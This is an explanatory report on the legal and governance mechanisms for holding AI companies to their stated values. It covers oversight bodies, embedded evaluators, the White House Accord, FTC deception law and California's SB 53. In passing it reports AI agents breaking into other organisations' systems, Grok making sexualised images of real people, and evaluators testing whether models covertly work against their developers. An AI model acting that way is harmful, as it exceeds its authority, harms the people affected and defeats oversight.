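| | OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust |
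|---|---|---|
| Who appoints its members | The Foundation's board | Anthropic chose the first trustees, who choose their successors |
| Power over a release | Can require safeguards or halt it | None directly |
| Power over the company's directors | None itself, but the Foundation appoints and removes them | Can elect a majority |
| Power over safety policy | Oversees safety and security practices | Anthropic must consult it on amendments and get its approval for some risk reports |
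| Known use | No publicly known case of halting a release | Has elected directors, including Jay Kreps in 2024 and Reed Hastings in 2025 |
| Who could enforce its powers | The two attorneys general, through the undertakings | Mainly Anthropic and its larger shareholders |

On paper, the committee could stop a dangerous model much faster than the Trust, which would have to persuade or replace the directors it had elected. But the committee is not fully separate from the company. At the time of the restructuring, nearly all the Foundation's directors, including the chief executive, Sam Altman, also sat on the company's board. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, was the exception. Anthropic's trustees are more detached from the business, but a large enough majority of shareholders can change the Trust's powers without the trustees' consent.

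It isn't clear whether OpenAI's committee had any part in shelving GPT-6.1 Astra. The head of safety systems, an employee, gave the public explanation. A committee can be useful without issuing an order, since managers may hold back a model they expect it to reject. Outsiders can't see when this happens.

Neither body is likely to notice a politically slanted prompt, because both exist mainly to deal with grave risks and a company may edit its deployed system thousands of times a year. An employee would have to report the edit, and the body would have to decide that political bias was its concern.

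The attorneys general are a further check. On 16 November 2026, Bonta sued the OpenAI Foundation and the company over incidents in which OpenAI's agents broke into other organisations' systems. But the reported grounds are public nuisance and unfair or fraudulent business practices, so the case may not test the 2025 undertakings.

Bonta also alleges that OpenAI answered his subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted messages, according to CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026). Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reported that OpenAI said it had engaged constructively with his office and would continue to do so. If Bonta's allegation is true, even an official with legal power to demand records can struggle to find out whether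 a company has kept its word.

### Evaluators inside the companies

On 12 September 2026 Amodei pledged that Anthropic would admit "embedded evaluators", outside experts who work inside the company with access like an employee's. Altman promised the same for OpenAI. Both companies have since admitted evaluators, but on quite different terms.

Anthropic first named Accenture, a consulting firm, as an embedded evaluator. Accenture's AI business, Faculty, would lead the work, and Anthropic is paying for it. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* cites an open letter from a group of evaluators, who argued that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess. Accenture would clearly not meet that standard, because it already ran a joint business group with Anthropic.

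The arrangement with METR, a nonprofit that investigates dangerous AI behaviour, is stronger. On 15 October Anthropic announced that six METR employees had office space, company hardware and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data or legally privileged information, and they normally can't see the design of the models. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that Anthropic can't veto METR's findings but can require narrowly defined redactions. METR may publicly object to a redaction without revealing the redacted content. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, Anthropic encourages staff to share information with the team as they would with a colleague working on the same risks.

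That last point could matter to the hypothetical engineer with a complaint about a prompt, because an employee who talks to an evaluator with the company's approval is much safer than one who sends documents to an outside group. The evaluators also don't depend on Anthropic to publish what they learn.

Not every evaluator gets these terms. Anthropic is developing three tiers of access, and evaluators in the lowest tier need its approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in that tier while it reviews the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic said it will consider giving SecureBio more access afterwards. Earlier that week, Reuters reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking significant control over what reviewers could publish because they feared leaks of trade secrets.

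OpenAI announced its first four evaluators on 16 November, the day California sued it. They can get unreleased versions of models, source code, training data and monitoring records, depending on the task. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes what each will do:

- Apollo Research will test whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would notice.
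- METR will assess alignment and monitoring, with a focus on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run.
- Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests.
- Goodfire will analyse models during training, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's researchers, though it will also publish its findings.

This work is valuable, but it doesn't give evaluators the access an employee has. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read Slack, where staff discuss their work. If an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, which makes it a poor place to take a complaint about management. OpenAI answered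 that evaluators could ask to speak to other employees, that no standards for such programmes existed yet, and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time.

In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that the programme doesn't meet Altman's pledge. He notes that OpenAI's announcement linked the programme to a different, weaker promise, the White House Accord. He hopes the pilot will lead to something closer to the original pledge. This is possible, since the pilot began only two months after Altman spoke.

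None of the four tasks, as OpenAI described them, covers who can edit ChatGPT's system prompt or whether an edit fits the Model Spec. METR's wider access at Anthropic might let it look into similar questions there, but its job is to examine serious risks.

### The White House Accord

President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), the companies agreed to four layers of control. They will monitor their models during training and deployment, have an internal team check that the controls work, bring in an independent external auditor or evaluator, and have an independent board committee oversee the whole arrangement.

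The first layer focuses on cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and models that gain unauthorized access to systems. A company could satisfy it while paying little attention to changes in the political slant or tone of its chatbot's answers.

The Accord also leaves the companies to decide what counts as an audit. Kumari points out in *US AI accord* that it doesn't appoint a common auditor or prescribe a testing method, although the companies agreed to meet regularly to develop standards. Desai (2026) adds in *Schellman CEO* that it doesn't define independence or set rules for handling conflicts of interest. An auditor could therefore help design a company's controls and then approve them. Desai runs a firm that sells accredited audits and would benefit from stricter rules, but her criticism is sound. Accenture's ties to Anthropic are an example of a conflict the Accord doesn't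 address.

By late November 2026, OpenAI had presented its four evaluators as support for its commitments under the Accord, and Anthropic had METR in its offices. Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI did not appear to have announced comparable arrangements. Such an arrangement would be a significant change for xAI, which has disclosed little about its internal checks since the Grok incidents. OpenAI already had a safety committee that might count as the required board committee, but the committee's independence is debatable because OpenAI's two boards overlap.

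The Accord is voluntary (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*), so no agency or court can enforce it directly. Amodei's and Altman's pledges to admit evaluators are not much more binding, since they made them in public statements, not in contracts with the public. An evaluator that has signed an agreement may be able to sue if the company withholds promised access, but it would probably get quicker results by saying publicly what it couldn't see. The company can also decline to renew the agreement, so an evaluator that wants to stay has some reason to be tactful.

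## Legal action when a model departs from what the company said

The White House Accord is voluntary, but a company that falsely tells customers it follows the Accord may be breaking the law by misleading them. Most legal action over AI companies' published values works this way. The authorities have to show only that a company misled people about what it was selling, not that it had a duty to adopt a particular principle or safeguard.

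### What counts as deception

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits "unfair or deceptive acts or practices". The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, has used the same three-part test for deception since 1983:

1. The company said something, left something out or did something that was likely to mislead people.
2. Those people were interpreting it reasonably in the circumstances.
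3. The point was material, meaning that it was likely to affect their decisions about the product.

The FTC doesn't have to find a particular customer who was deceived by the claim, as the advocacy group Free Press (2026) noted in comments to the agency. It also doesn't have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone. It considers the overall impression an advertisement gives, so a correction in small print may not be enough to fix a misleading one.

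The first penalty is often mild. Users can't sue under Section 5 of the FTC Act, and the FTC usually can't fine a first offender. In *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), the Supreme Court took away the agency's main way of recovering customers' money in court. A first case normally ends with an order, often lasting 20 years, that forbids the company to repeat the deception, and breaking that order can lead to large fines.

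Every state has a law against deceptive business practices that its attorney general can enforce, and most states let consumers sue too. In California, the attorney general can seek up to $2,500 for each violation, so the total can be large when a product has millions of users. But a consumer who sues under the state's unfair competition law must have lost money or property, and someone who uses a chatbot for free will struggle to show that.

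### How privacy promises became enforceable

In the late 1990s, no general US law required websites to protect their visitors' data. Many companies published privacy policies anyway, and the FTC began to treat breaking them as deception. Its first such case, in 1998, was against GeoCities, which hosted personal web pages. The FTC alleged that GeoCities had passed on users' details after saying it wouldn't do so without permission. Three later cases are especially relevant to AI companies.

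In 2001, an employee of the drug company Eli Lilly sent an email to 669 people who had signed up for medication reminders, many of them Prozac users, and accidentally showed every recipient's address to all the others. Although the disclosure was an accident, the FTC alleged that Lilly's promise of confidentiality was deceptive because the company hadn't trained or supervised its staff well enough to keep it. By the same reasoning, a company that promises to control its prompts may be liable when one employee gets around weak controls.

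Gateway Learning, which sold the reading course Hooked on Phonics, promised not to share customers' data without their consent. It then rented the data out and rewrote its policy to permit this. In 2004 the FTC alleged that applying the new policy to data collected under the old one was unfair. The case suggests some protection against companies that amend a promise to escape it, but that protection may not apply to much of what AI companies do. Gateway still held data that people had handed over because of the old promise, and a chatbot's answers next month don't depend on last month's specification in the same way. A customer who bought a year's subscription because of that specification would have a better argument.

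Facebook settled charges that it had misled users about their privacy by accepting an order that became final in 2012. In 2019 it agreed to pay $5 billion for breaking that order.

Nearly all of the FTC's privacy cases ended in settlements, so judges have tested few of the theories behind them.

### Why vague values fail as puffery

Privacy promises were enforceable because many were specific. Judges generally dismiss claims based on puffery, meaning statements too vague or promotional for anyone to treat as fact.

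In *Prager University v. Google* (2020), a conservative media organisation sued after YouTube restricted some of its videos, arguing that YouTube had falsely advertised itself as a place for free expression. A federal appeals court held that lofty statements such as YouTube's "everyone deserves to have a voice" were opinion or puffery, and that YouTube's explanations of its moderation rules weren't advertising. The claim arose under a different federal law, but a court would probably take a similar view of OpenAI's belief that AI should be "fair, safe, and freely available".

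The Model Spec's pledge on objectivity is much more definite. If OpenAI broke the pledge, it would struggle to argue that nobody could have taken it seriously. It might argue instead that few ordinary users had read the pledge, so the breach was unlikely to affect what they did. An authority would therefore have a stronger case if the same pledge appeared in an advertisement.

Under the FTC's long-standing approach, if a claim has two reasonable meanings and one is false, the company is responsible for the false one. Anthropic therefore couldn't rely on the narrow meaning of "models" in its statement that it never intentionally degrades them. The lower default effort in Claude Code would still be a weak basis for a case, because Anthropic announced it and let users reverse it.

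Attorneys general are now testing which company statements are deceptive and which are only puffery. In June 2026 Florida sued OpenAI and Altman under the state's deceptive practices law. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) quotes OpenAI's statement that safety is "core to our mission", which sounds like puffery, as does Altman's description of GPT-5 as a team of experts in the user's pocket. The state's stronger claims are that OpenAI assured parents ChatGPT was safe for teenagers, and that advertisements showing it running farms and fixing cars didn't disclose that it makes mistakes. The complaint also cites the Model Spec as evidence that OpenAI's nonprofit parent sets the rules for ChatGPT and so belongs in the case. Florida wants the court to stop OpenAI from misrepresenting ChatGPT as safe, according to EPIC's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman*.

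Eight more states filed separate suits on 14 October. Arab News reports in *Eight US states sue AI giant OpenAI* that they accuse OpenAI of misleading people into thinking that ChatGPT undergoes adequate safety testing. Whether a company ran a particular test is a question of fact, but whether its testing was "adequate" is partly a matter of opinion, so much will depend on OpenAI's exact words. OpenAI replied that it had built protections for children into ChatGPT and would keep improving them. The alleged conduct may all predate the version for teenagers that it introduced in August. Levy (2026) notes in *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* that the suits followed Meta's $18 billion settlement over children's safety. That gives OpenAI reason to take them seriously, even if some of the claims are vague.

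### The FTC's proposal on steering

The FTC's *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) mainly concerns companies that secretly slant their chatbots' answers, which is not the main issue in any of those suits. The agency proposed the statement on 1 July 2026, and the commissioners voted 2-0 to publish it for comment. An executive order that President Trump issued in December 2025 had directed the agency to write it.

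The FTC argues that AI companies have told their customers, "explicitly and implicitly", that their systems faithfully pursue the goals users set or would expect, within the limits of the technology (quoted in Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026)). As evidence it cites the companies' own marketing, according to Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC seeks comment on AI accuracy policy statement* (2026). Users can therefore reasonably expect a chatbot to aim for truthful answers, and a company that steers it towards something else without telling them is probably deceiving them. The FTC's example is a developer that secretly trains a model to correct what the developer regards as "historical injustices" in the facts.

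The FTC does not treat ordinary hallucinations, in which a model makes things up because of technical limits, as deceptive in themselves. But a company could break the law by misrepresenting how often they happen.

A company could avoid liability by disclosing the steering. Under the FTC's *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), as reproduced by Compliance Alliance, the disclosure would have to "make clear" that the company is putting other objectives ahead of the ones users requested or would expect. A line buried in the terms of service might not be enough, and neither might a single notice that later advertising contradicted. On this view, publishing a long behaviour specification would not by itself protect a company, since most people who use a chatbot never read one.

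The proposal also challenges state law. In the FTC's view, Colorado's AI Act can make developers liable when their customers use AI in ways that discriminate, even after a recent revision. A developer might then alter its model's answers on hiring or lending to reduce that risk. The FTC (2026) said the law appears to "coerce companies" into changing outputs to suit the state's ideology, and that federal law overrides it where the two conflict. A company that deceived users to comply with Colorado's law would have no defence.

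This part of the argument has a weakness, because a company that can avoid deception by disclosing the adjustment can comply with both Colorado's law and the federal ban on deception. The two would directly conflict only if Colorado prohibited the disclosure. Arnold & Porter expects the FTC might reply that state laws are also invalid when they obstruct a federal law's purpose, but obstruction is harder to establish, especially from a policy statement.

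The FTC has apparently not adopted the proposed policy statement. Comments closed on 31 July, and the agency gave no date for a final version, according to PYMNTS's *The FTC Is Coming for AI's Honesty Problem*. DiResta's *The Federal Trade Commission's Current Approach to AI Regulation* still called it a proposed statement in September, and there was no sign of a final one by late November. Adoption would have a limited effect, because a policy statement describes how the agency intends to use its powers but doesn't bind courts, and the FTC can already bring a deception case without one.

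### Objections to the proposal

Critics dispute the FTC's idea of accuracy. The law firm ZwillGen argues in *Truth Isn't a Factory Setting* (2026) that the agency misunderstands how companies build AI systems. Developers choose a model's training data and decide which answers to reward, so the model has no natural, accurate state for them to distort. Many questions people ask also have no single correct answer. The National Consumer Law Center, which represents people on low incomes, objects in *Proposed Policy Would Create Confusion and Reduce Compliance with Antidiscrimination Laws* that the FTC treats any attempt to remove bias as a loss of accuracy. If a lending model rates one group as riskier than it is, correcting the error makes the model more accurate.

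Deception can also be hard to prove. PYMNTS points out that AI systems give different answers to the same question and that the FTC has no test to separate an honest mistake from a deliberate one. This is a serious problem for anyone who can see only the answers, as the unexplained shift in Grok 4's scores showed. It is less serious for the FTC, which can demand the system prompt, the record of who changed it and staff messages about it. Steptoe's *FTC proposes policy statement addressing AI accuracy under state AI laws* advises companies to document their decisions about steering. Good change control creates such records, so it would produce much of the evidence in a deception case, for or against the company.

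A more fundamental objection concerns free speech. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, told the FTC to withdraw the proposal because it would make the agency the judge of which AI outputs are accurate enough. EFF (2026) called this a judgement based on viewpoint, which the First Amendment normally forbids, and argued that compulsory disclaimers would make the problem worse. The ACLU (2026) took the more qualified position that some uses of AI models involve protected speech or editorial activity and others don't. The FTC would probably answer that it is policing misleading commercial claims, which the First Amendment doesn't protect.

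That answer works best when the company has made a clear factual claim about how it runs its chatbot. If a company says it gives its model no political instructions, an agency can check the prompt without deciding which politics are right. It works much less well when the FTC relies on an implied promise of accuracy, because the agency then has to decide what an undistorted answer would have been.

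EFF also argues that the FTC lacks the power to do this under Section 5 and can't override state laws that Congress has left in place. It fears jawboning, meaning informal government pressure on companies' speech, because the proposal is vague and came from a presidential order. A company might change its chatbot's answers on a contested subject to avoid an investigation, even if it would have won in court. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson has said the final policy should advance Trump's goals for AI. The wording would cover a slant in any direction, but companies have some reason to doubt the agency would pursue every slant equally.

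Sayyed (2026), in *Comment of Bilal Sayyed on the Federal Trade Commission’s Proposed Policy Statement*, agreed that people deserve to know when a company has designed a system to pursue materially different goals from the ones they expect. He thought several elements of the proposal rested on sound Section 5 principles, while others departed from the FTC's usual analysis. This seems about right. The FTC could bring a strong case over secret steering under established principles if it based the case on something the company had said.

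### A worked example

Suppose a company sells a chatbot for $20 a month. Its advertisements read: "It seeks the truth. We never tell it what to think about politics." The company then adds a line to the system prompt instructing the chatbot to tell anyone who asks about the minimum wage that it should not rise.

The first element is a misleading statement or omission. "It seeks the truth" might be puffery on its own, but the second sentence is a factual claim about the company's own conduct, and the prompt shows that it is false. The FTC wouldn't need to show that the chatbot's answer was wrong. Even if many economists agreed with the answer, the company would still have told the chatbot what to think.

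The next element is whether a reasonable person would be misled. Users can't see the prompt, and a fluent argument against raising the minimum wage wouldn't look suspicious. The company could respond that everybody knows chatbots make mistakes and that developers shape their answers, but someone who expects errors doesn't necessarily expect planted opinions, particularly after reading that there are none.

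The company's best argument is that any deception was not material, because the instruction affects one question among millions and a customer who bought the chatbot to write software may never ask it. But the FTC presumes that express claims are material, since companies rarely pay to advertise things they think customers don't care about. The company would therefore have to explain why it advertised its political independence.

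So the FTC would probably win, but changing the facts can change the result.

| Change to the facts | Probable result |
|---|---|
| The chief executive approved the edit | Strong case |
| An employee made it secretly, and the company removed it the same day | Weak case, unless the company had also promised secure controls |
| An employee made it secretly, and the company found it but left it in place for a month | Strong case from the day the company found it |
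| The company published the prompt on GitHub the same day and kept the advertisement | Fairly strong case |
| The chatbot displayed a clear notice with every affected answer, and the company withdrew the advertisement | Little or no case |
| The company's only public claim was that it wanted to "help people understand the world" | Weak case without the FTC's theory of implied promises |

The chief executive's approval authorises the edit under the company's rules, but it weakens the company's legal position because the approval record shows that the company knew its advertisement was false.

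A company has a better excuse if a rogue employee caused the departure. The excuse isn't complete, because the FTC doesn't have to prove intent, but a company that had sound controls and acted quickly has not obviously misled anyone about how it runs its product. The result could be different if the company had advertised that no employee could change the prompt alone. The FTC could then follow its case against Eli Lilly and ask whether the company had done enough to make that claim true. xAI's May 2025 promise to stop employees from changing Grok's prompt without review could create this kind of risk.

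Publishing the prompt makes the edit easier to find, but the test concerns the ordinary customer, who has probably seen the advertisement and never visited GitHub. Publication would help the company more against a claim by a software developer who would be expected to read technical documents. It would also count in the company's favour when the FTC decided whether to bring a case.

### Why users rarely win in contract

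A user might also claim that the company broke its contract, but the contract is usually the terms of service, which don't contain the company's stated values. In 2025, OpenAI's US terms offered ChatGPT "as is" and without warranties, limited OpenAI's liability to $100 or the amount the user had paid in the past year, whichever was greater, and required individual arbitration for most disputes. Terms like these also generally allow the company to change the service, so the contract permits changes in ChatGPT's answers.

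Courts have been reluctant to treat other published policies as part of a contract. After the 11 September 2001 attacks, Northwest Airlines gave passenger records to NASA for security research, although the privacy policy on its website suggested that it wouldn't share them that way. Passengers sued, and in 2004 a federal judge in Minnesota held that the policy wasn't a contract, noting that the passengers hadn't claimed to have read it. A judge in North Dakota dismissed a similar suit because broad statements of company policy don't generally create contracts.

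A user who gets past this also has to show a loss. JetBlue's passengers brought much the same claim, and in 2005 a federal judge in New York accepted that they might have had a contract based on the privacy policy, but they lost because they couldn't show that sharing the data had cost them any money. A ChatGPT user who got a slanted answer about the minimum wage would probably struggle to show any loss beyond perhaps a month's subscription.

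Consumers in the European Union have somewhat more protection. Under a 2019 directive on digital services, if a change isn't needed to keep the service working, the company can make it only if the contract gives a valid reason, and it must tell the consumer clearly. If the change makes the service worse in more than a minor way, the consumer can cancel free of charge. It is unclear whether a political slant would count as making the service worse.

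Large business customers can solve most of these problems by negotiation. A bank that buys access to a model can ask for a fixed snapshot, notice of changes to filters, and a right to end the contract if the model fails agreed tests. It can also attach the relevant pages of a behaviour specification to the contract, so that it can sue over commitments that were otherwise only public aspirations.

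### What investors can do

Shareholders have sued companies over broken ethics codes, mostly without success. In 2010 Mark Hurd, the chief executive of Hewlett-Packard, resigned after an investigation into his relationship with a contractor found that he had submitted inaccurate expense reports, and the company's shares fell. A pension fund argued that Hewlett-Packard had misled investors by promoting its ethics code while its chief executive was breaking it. In *Retail Wholesale & Department Store Union Local 338 Retirement Fund v. Hewlett-Packard* (2017), a federal appeals court rejected the claim. It held that such a code is "inherently aspirational". Hewlett-Packard had set out how people at the company should behave, without saying that everyone did.

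The court added that US securities rules effectively required Hewlett-Packard to publish a code, so investors couldn't infer much from its having one. AI companies might make the same argument about safety frameworks that the law requires them to publish. The argument would be less convincing for a framework that contains specific statements about tests the company has run.

In *Singh v. Cigna* (2019), the insurer Cigna had told investors it had policies and procedures for complying with the rules of Medicare, the US health programme for older people. In January 2016 the government found serious violations and stopped Cigna from enrolling new Medicare customers in some of its plans. Another appeals court held that Cigna's statements were too generic for a reasonable investor to rely on, and called those in its ethics code "a textbook example" of puffery.

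Courts are more likely to allow lawsuits over specific false statements than over vague assurances. In 2018 Google discovered a fault that had exposed the private data of users of Google+, its social network. Google's parent company, Alphabet, then told investors in two quarterly reports that the risks to its business had not materially changed. In 2021 an appeals court allowed shareholders to sue over those reports, while rejecting claims based on vaguer assurances. Alphabet later settled for $350 million.

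An AI company can commit securities fraud whether or not it is publicly traded. If it is publicly traded, shareholders can sue together, and they needn't have read the Model Spec or a safety report themselves, because a court can presume that the market price reflected the company's public statements. They must still show that the company made a false statement intentionally or recklessly, and that they lost money when the truth came out. If the false statement was in a document used to sell new shares, they can sue the company without proving that it knew the statement was false.

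Anthropic has been exposed to these claims since it went public in November 2026. Its prospectus warned of "unknown legal risks" from rogue AI agents, according to a headline in NDTV Profit's *US FTC Launches Sweeping Probe Into OpenAI, Anthropic, Other AI Labs*. Such warnings protect a company if it describes the risk honestly, but much less if it presents something that has already happened as only a possibility, as Alphabet was accused of doing.

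Securities law is a poor way to enforce most promises about a model's behaviour, though, because few breaches affect the share price. If Anthropic falsely said it had secured its model's weights and a thief took them, investors might lose billions. A secret instruction about the minimum wage probably wouldn't cause such losses unless it led to a scandal that drove away customers.

### Musk's attempt to enforce OpenAI's mission

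Musk tried to enforce a broader promise. He helped found OpenAI as a nonprofit in 2015 and gave it about $38 million. Its founding announcement described its aim of benefiting humanity "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". In 2024 Musk sued the organisation, Altman and its president, Greg Brockman, arguing that they had taken his donations for a charitable purpose and then turned OpenAI into a business for their own benefit.

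By the time the case came to trial in spring 2026, Musk's main claim was that his gifts had created a charitable trust, which OpenAI had breached. This was a better argument than an ordinary contract claim, because no signed agreement clearly required OpenAI to remain a nonprofit. In May the jury found that Musk had waited too long to sue. The judge accepted the finding and dismissed his claims, and Musk said he would appeal.

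The jury didn't have to decide whether anyone could enforce OpenAI's mission, so that question remains open. The case also showed that it is hard to time a lawsuit when a company changes gradually. OpenAI moved away from its original form in stages, adding a profit-making arm in 2019, taking further investment from Microsoft and fully restructuring in 2025. A donor who sues at the first step may seem to be overreacting, but by the time the change is obvious it may be too late to sue. The attorneys general of California and Delaware are better placed, because they supervise charities and can negotiate conditions before a restructuring takes effect, as they did with OpenAI.

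Musk's suit failed, but it brought out evidence that Florida used in its own complaint. Within weeks of lawyers questioning Brockman in court about his private diary, Florida had quoted the diary, including a line from 2017 that "[we] cannot say we are committed to the non-profit".

### Grok's sexualised images

Musk's company xAI faced legal action in January 2026 over images edited by Grok. Users of X had been asking Grok to edit photographs of real people, including children, so that they appeared undressed or in sexual poses, and Grok had often complied. Regulators in several countries opened investigations within weeks, and none of these required evidence that xAI had broken a promise.

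Ofcom, the British communications regulator, opened a formal investigation of X on 12 January under the Online Safety Act. The act requires platforms to assess the risk that users will see illegal content and to protect them from it, and Ofcom can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide revenue for breaches. In California, Bonta sent xAI a letter on 16 January demanding that it stop creating and distributing such images. The letter partly cites state laws against sexual deepfakes and child abuse material.

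The European Commission followed on 26 January under the Digital Services Act, which covers large online platforms. It asked, among other things, whether X had properly assessed the risks of Grok's features before releasing them in the EU. The Act requires the largest platforms to do this before they introduce a feature likely to have a critical effect on those risks. This requirement applies to the change itself, regardless of what the company has said about its values.

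Enforcing a law that prohibits the content or requires a safeguard is more direct than bringing a deception case. The regulator doesn't have to argue about puffery or what users expected, and the company can't avoid liability by publishing a disclosure or amending its policy. But this works only where such a law already exists. Sexual images of children are illegal almost everywhere, whereas a one-sided answer about the minimum wage is legal and, in the United States, may well be protected speech. When a model is politically slanted, an authority can often act only if the company has made a false statement.

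### The FTC's inquiry and New York's new unit

The FTC confirmed on 30 September 2026 that it was investigating leading AI companies. *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* (Capelouto and Gold, 2026) reported that the inquiry also covered METR, which evaluates models for OpenAI and Anthropic. According to NDTV Profit, Ferguson began the inquiry before OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face, so that incident wasn't the original reason for it.

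On 14 October the FTC sent Anthropic and OpenAI civil investigative demands, which are similar to subpoenas. Each runs to more than 50 pages and asks for documents on security incidents and safeguards, according to a source quoted in Curi's *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (2026). The FTC also asked for marketing materials and documents on privacy policies, and it planned to send demands to other AI organisations and to make senior executives testify. An FTC spokesperson confirmed the demands to CBS News, but not all of these details (*FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, 2026).

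The request for marketing materials suggests that the FTC wants to compare what the companies told the public with what they did, but it doesn't show that the FTC has found a discrepancy. *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks* (Keith, 2026) notes that the FTC confirmed the inquiry without saying whether it had found any violation. No further step had become public by late November. The inquiry may end in an order, a lawsuit or no action. Because it reportedly focuses on security incidents, it is also uncertain whether the FTC will look at prompt edits or political slant.

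The agency's priorities can also change with the administration. Trump's AI Action Plan directed the FTC to reconsider old cases that unduly burdened innovation, and the agency set aside its order against Rytr, which sold an AI writing tool. DiResta describes this as a move away from legal theories that might hold back AI, while the FTC continues to pursue companies that make false claims about what their AI products can do.

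States can act when the FTC doesn't. On 17 November New York's attorney general, Letitia James, announced an AI Safety, Standards, Enforcement, and Transparency (ASSET) Unit. It appears to be the first state enforcement team devoted entirely to AI, according to Legal 500's *NYAG’s New ASSET Unit Signals Increasing AI-Related Enforcement Activity From States* (2026). In late November James's office was still hiring lawyers for it. The unit will lead enforcement of the RAISE Act, New York's law on advanced AI, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. A separate state office has opened registration for the developers the law covers and will oversee their incident reports, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

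The unit will also support investigations elsewhere in the attorney general's office, where lawyers can use the state's ordinary consumer protection laws. Crowell & Moring's *New York Attorney General Establishes First-of-its-Kind AI Enforcement Unit* (2026) advises companies to make sure their public claims about AI match documented practices. James's office has encouraged people who work in AI to report wrongdoing. This could matter more than the unit's size, because outsiders are unlikely to notice a secret prompt edit.

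## Laws that require a company to follow its own safety framework

Since 1 January 2026, California's SB 53 has required the largest AI developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. Each company writes its own framework, and the state can seek penalties if the company doesn't follow it. A breach can therefore be illegal even if the company admits it and has deceived no one.

### What SB 53 requires

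SB 53 followed a stricter bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. The earlier bill would have required annual outside audits and a way to shut models down. Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes SB 53 as a lighter approach, with "requirements that companies can fill in as they establish best practices".

The law's text, California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), applies to companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. Most of the duties fall on "large frontier developers", whose revenue, together with that of affiliated companies, exceeded $500 million in the previous year. A large developer must:

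- publish a framework on ten subjects, including how it identifies dangerous capabilities, reduces the risks and uses outside assessors
- comply with that framework and review it at least once a year
- publish any material change to the framework, with a justification, within 30 days
- publish a report when it deploys a new model or a "substantially modified" version of an old one
- send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from its own internal use of its models
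- report "critical safety incidents" to that office within 15 days
- avoid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, how it manages that risk, or whether it follows its framework.

Smaller developers above the computing threshold have some of these duties too, but the law's penalties apply only to the large ones.

SB 53's rule on amendments is looser than some companies' own rules. It appears to let a company follow an amended framework for up to a month before publishing it, while Anthropic's policy requires the company to publish a change by the day it takes effect.

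The ban on false statements has an exception for statements that the company made in good faith and that were reasonable in the circumstances, but this exception doesn't extend to failing to comply with the framework. Suppose a company has promised to test every new model for its ability to help make biological weapons. Managers announce that a model has passed because a colleague wrongly told them so, when the test was never run. The company may have a defence for the false statement, but that defence would not cover its failure to run the test.

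The penalty for a violation depends on its severity and can't exceed $1 million. The law doesn't specify how to count violations, so running a model for 30 days without a promised safeguard might count as one violation or 30. A company with $10 billion in annual revenue takes in $1 million in less than an hour, so the publicity would probably hurt it more than a single penalty.

Only the attorney general can sue for the penalty, and only after finding out about the breach. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objected that the law "provides no systematic way to verify compliance" and leaves enforcement dependent on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's own suspicions.

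### Which promises and changes the law covers

The framework only has to address catastrophic risk, which in SB 53 means roughly mass casualties or more than $1 billion in damage from certain kinds of conduct by a model. Most of what AI companies publish about their values concerns other subjects. The law doesn't cover OpenAI's pledge not to slant ChatGPT through system messages, or most of Anthropic's constitution. The prompt edit that made Grok bring up "white genocide" would not have violated SB 53 even if the law had been in force in May 2025.

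One of the ten subjects the framework must cover comes close to change control: how the company secures "unreleased model weights from unauthorized modification or transfer by internal or external parties". This requirement applies only to weights, so a company can comply without describing who may edit its system prompt or filters. The word "unreleased" is unclear. It probably includes the weights of a model that customers use through an API, because the company has released access to the model but not the weights. However, a company could argue that it means only models that nobody outside the company can use yet.

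SB 53 covers some filter changes. If a company's framework promises that a model will run behind a filter for biological weapons, switching the filter off could violate the law, even if nobody misuses the model. Switching off a filter for insults would have no legal effect under SB 53.

A company has to report an unauthorised change to a model's weights to the state as a critical safety incident only if the change results in death or bodily injury. If an employee trained a hidden political loyalty into a model, and the company found and removed it before anyone was hurt, the company wouldn't have to report it as an unauthorised modification.

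### When a changed model needs a new report

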